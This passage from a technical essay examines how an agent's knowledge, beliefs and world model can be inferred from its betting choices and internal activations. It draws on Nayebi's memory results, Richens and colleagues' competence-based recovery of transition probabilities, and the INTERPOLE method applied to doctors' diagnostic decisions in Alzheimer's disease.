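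Nayebi's approach to hidden states tells us more about memory. The agent bets on whether a given series of actions will lead to a given observation. Suppose that two histories end in the same observation, but the event has a 90 per cent chance after one and a 10 per cent chance after the other. An agent whose memory is identical in both cases must bet the same way, so it wins half its bets on average, while the best agent wins 90 per cent. Its failure rate is

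$$1 - \frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 44\%.$$

Any agent with a lower failure rate on these bets must store the two histories differently in memory. This result is more useful for interpretability than the original theorem because it guarantees that the memory contains a difference to find. It also supports the earlier explanation that probes worked on the robot hand and the blind navigator because their tasks required memory. The guarantee covers only distinctions that matter to the bets, and it doesn't ensure that a linear probe can read them.

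Simple bets show only whether an event is more likely than not. An agent that bets on a successful grasp might put the chance of success at 0.7 or at 0.9. To estimate this probability, Nayebi has the agent choose between the bet and each of several lotteries with known odds. With ten lotteries whose chances of winning run from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1, an optimal agent facing a 0.7 chance of success prefers the bet to seven of them, which gives an estimate of 0.7.

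Perfect transition probabilities would give the chance that a cup will fall if the robot pushes it. But as Nayebi shows, they don't generally determine whether a cup that fell after a push would have stayed upright without it. An investigator would need to know this to decide whether the robot caused an accident.

### When the agent is less competent than assumed

Suppose the robot with the cup switches buttons at $k = 6$ instead of 7. It may underestimate its grasp, since switching at 6 is optimal if it puts the chance of success at 0.6. Or it may have the correct value of 0.7 but favour the left button, pressing it whenever the left alternative has more than a one in three chance. Both robots make the same choice for every $k$, so the procedure returns 0.55 for both. This is below the actual chance of success in both cases, and for the second robot it also misrepresents what the robot knows.

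A guarantee of competence excludes both explanations. At $k = 6$, the robot chooses a 35.0 per cent chance of success over a 65.0 per cent one, a failure rate of 46 per cent relative to the better option. Knowing that $\delta$ was below 0.46 would therefore rule out such a robot. Without the guarantee, many combinations of beliefs, preferences and mistakes could explain the same choices.

Richens and colleagues argue that assuming competence is a safer starting point than assuming a world model, because people can measure competence. But $\delta$ compares the agent with the best possible one, and calculating the best possible success rate requires the transition probabilities. The researchers knew these because they had generated the environment. An auditor who has tested the grasp often enough to verify $\delta$ will already know how often it succeeds, so the procedure would show what the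 policy reflects but add little to what the auditor knows about the world. It could add more if the auditor checked competence on some goals and assumed it for the rest.

We can also assume only that the agent acts nearly optimally by its own model, whether or not that model is accurate. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure then recovers the agent's model instead of the true probabilities. This gives the right answer for the robot that underestimates its grasp, but not for the one that favours the left button.

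Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour, has a similar problem. In *Explaining by Imitating*, Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023) note that such methods usually assume the agent behaves optimally, and that versions for partly hidden environments also assume its beliefs are unbiased. Suppose a doctor orders too few scans because she underestimates how common a disease is. A method that assumes her beliefs are accurate has to attribute the missing scans to something else, such as her not caring much about finding the disease.

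Their own method, INTERPOLE, makes neither assumption. It uses only records of past decisions, and they applied it to the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. It describes a doctor's belief $b_t$ as a set of probabilities over possible conditions, such as mild cognitive impairment. After an action $a_t$ and a result $z_t$, the belief becomes

$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto \sum_s b_t(s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_t)\, O(z_t \mid a_t, s').$$

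Here $T$ describes how the doctor expects the patient's condition to change, and $O$ which results she expects to see. Both can be wrong. Each possible action $a$ has a typical belief $\mu_a$, and the doctor is most likely to take the action whose typical belief is closest to her own:

$$\pi(a \mid b) \propto e^{-\eta \lVert b - \mu_a \rVert^2}.$$

She does so more consistently as $\eta$ increases. INTERPOLE searches for the beliefs and the decision rule that together make the records most probable.

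This removes the assumption of competence but not the underlying ambiguity. A doctor who puts the chance of disease at 30 per cent and orders a scan above 25 per cent makes the same decision as one who puts it at 50 per cent and orders a scan above 45 per cent. A long series of decisions can help to tell them apart, because the same update rule has to fit the whole series. The search also favours values of $T$ and $O$ that predict the patients' actual test results. This constrains the inferred beliefs, but it may pull them towards the truth even when the doctor's real beliefs were biased.

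For robots, it would be useful to combine evidence from choices with evidence from activations, because the two methods fail in different circumstances. As Richens and colleagues point out, an agent may have an accurate model but plan badly with it, so a probe could find knowledge that the agent's choices don't reveal. In π0.5, probes identified the type of instruction almost perfectly, although the robot often ignored what the instruction said. The robot with the table of first moves is the reverse case, because its choices reveal the probability of a successful grasp, but a probe might find no number that represents it.
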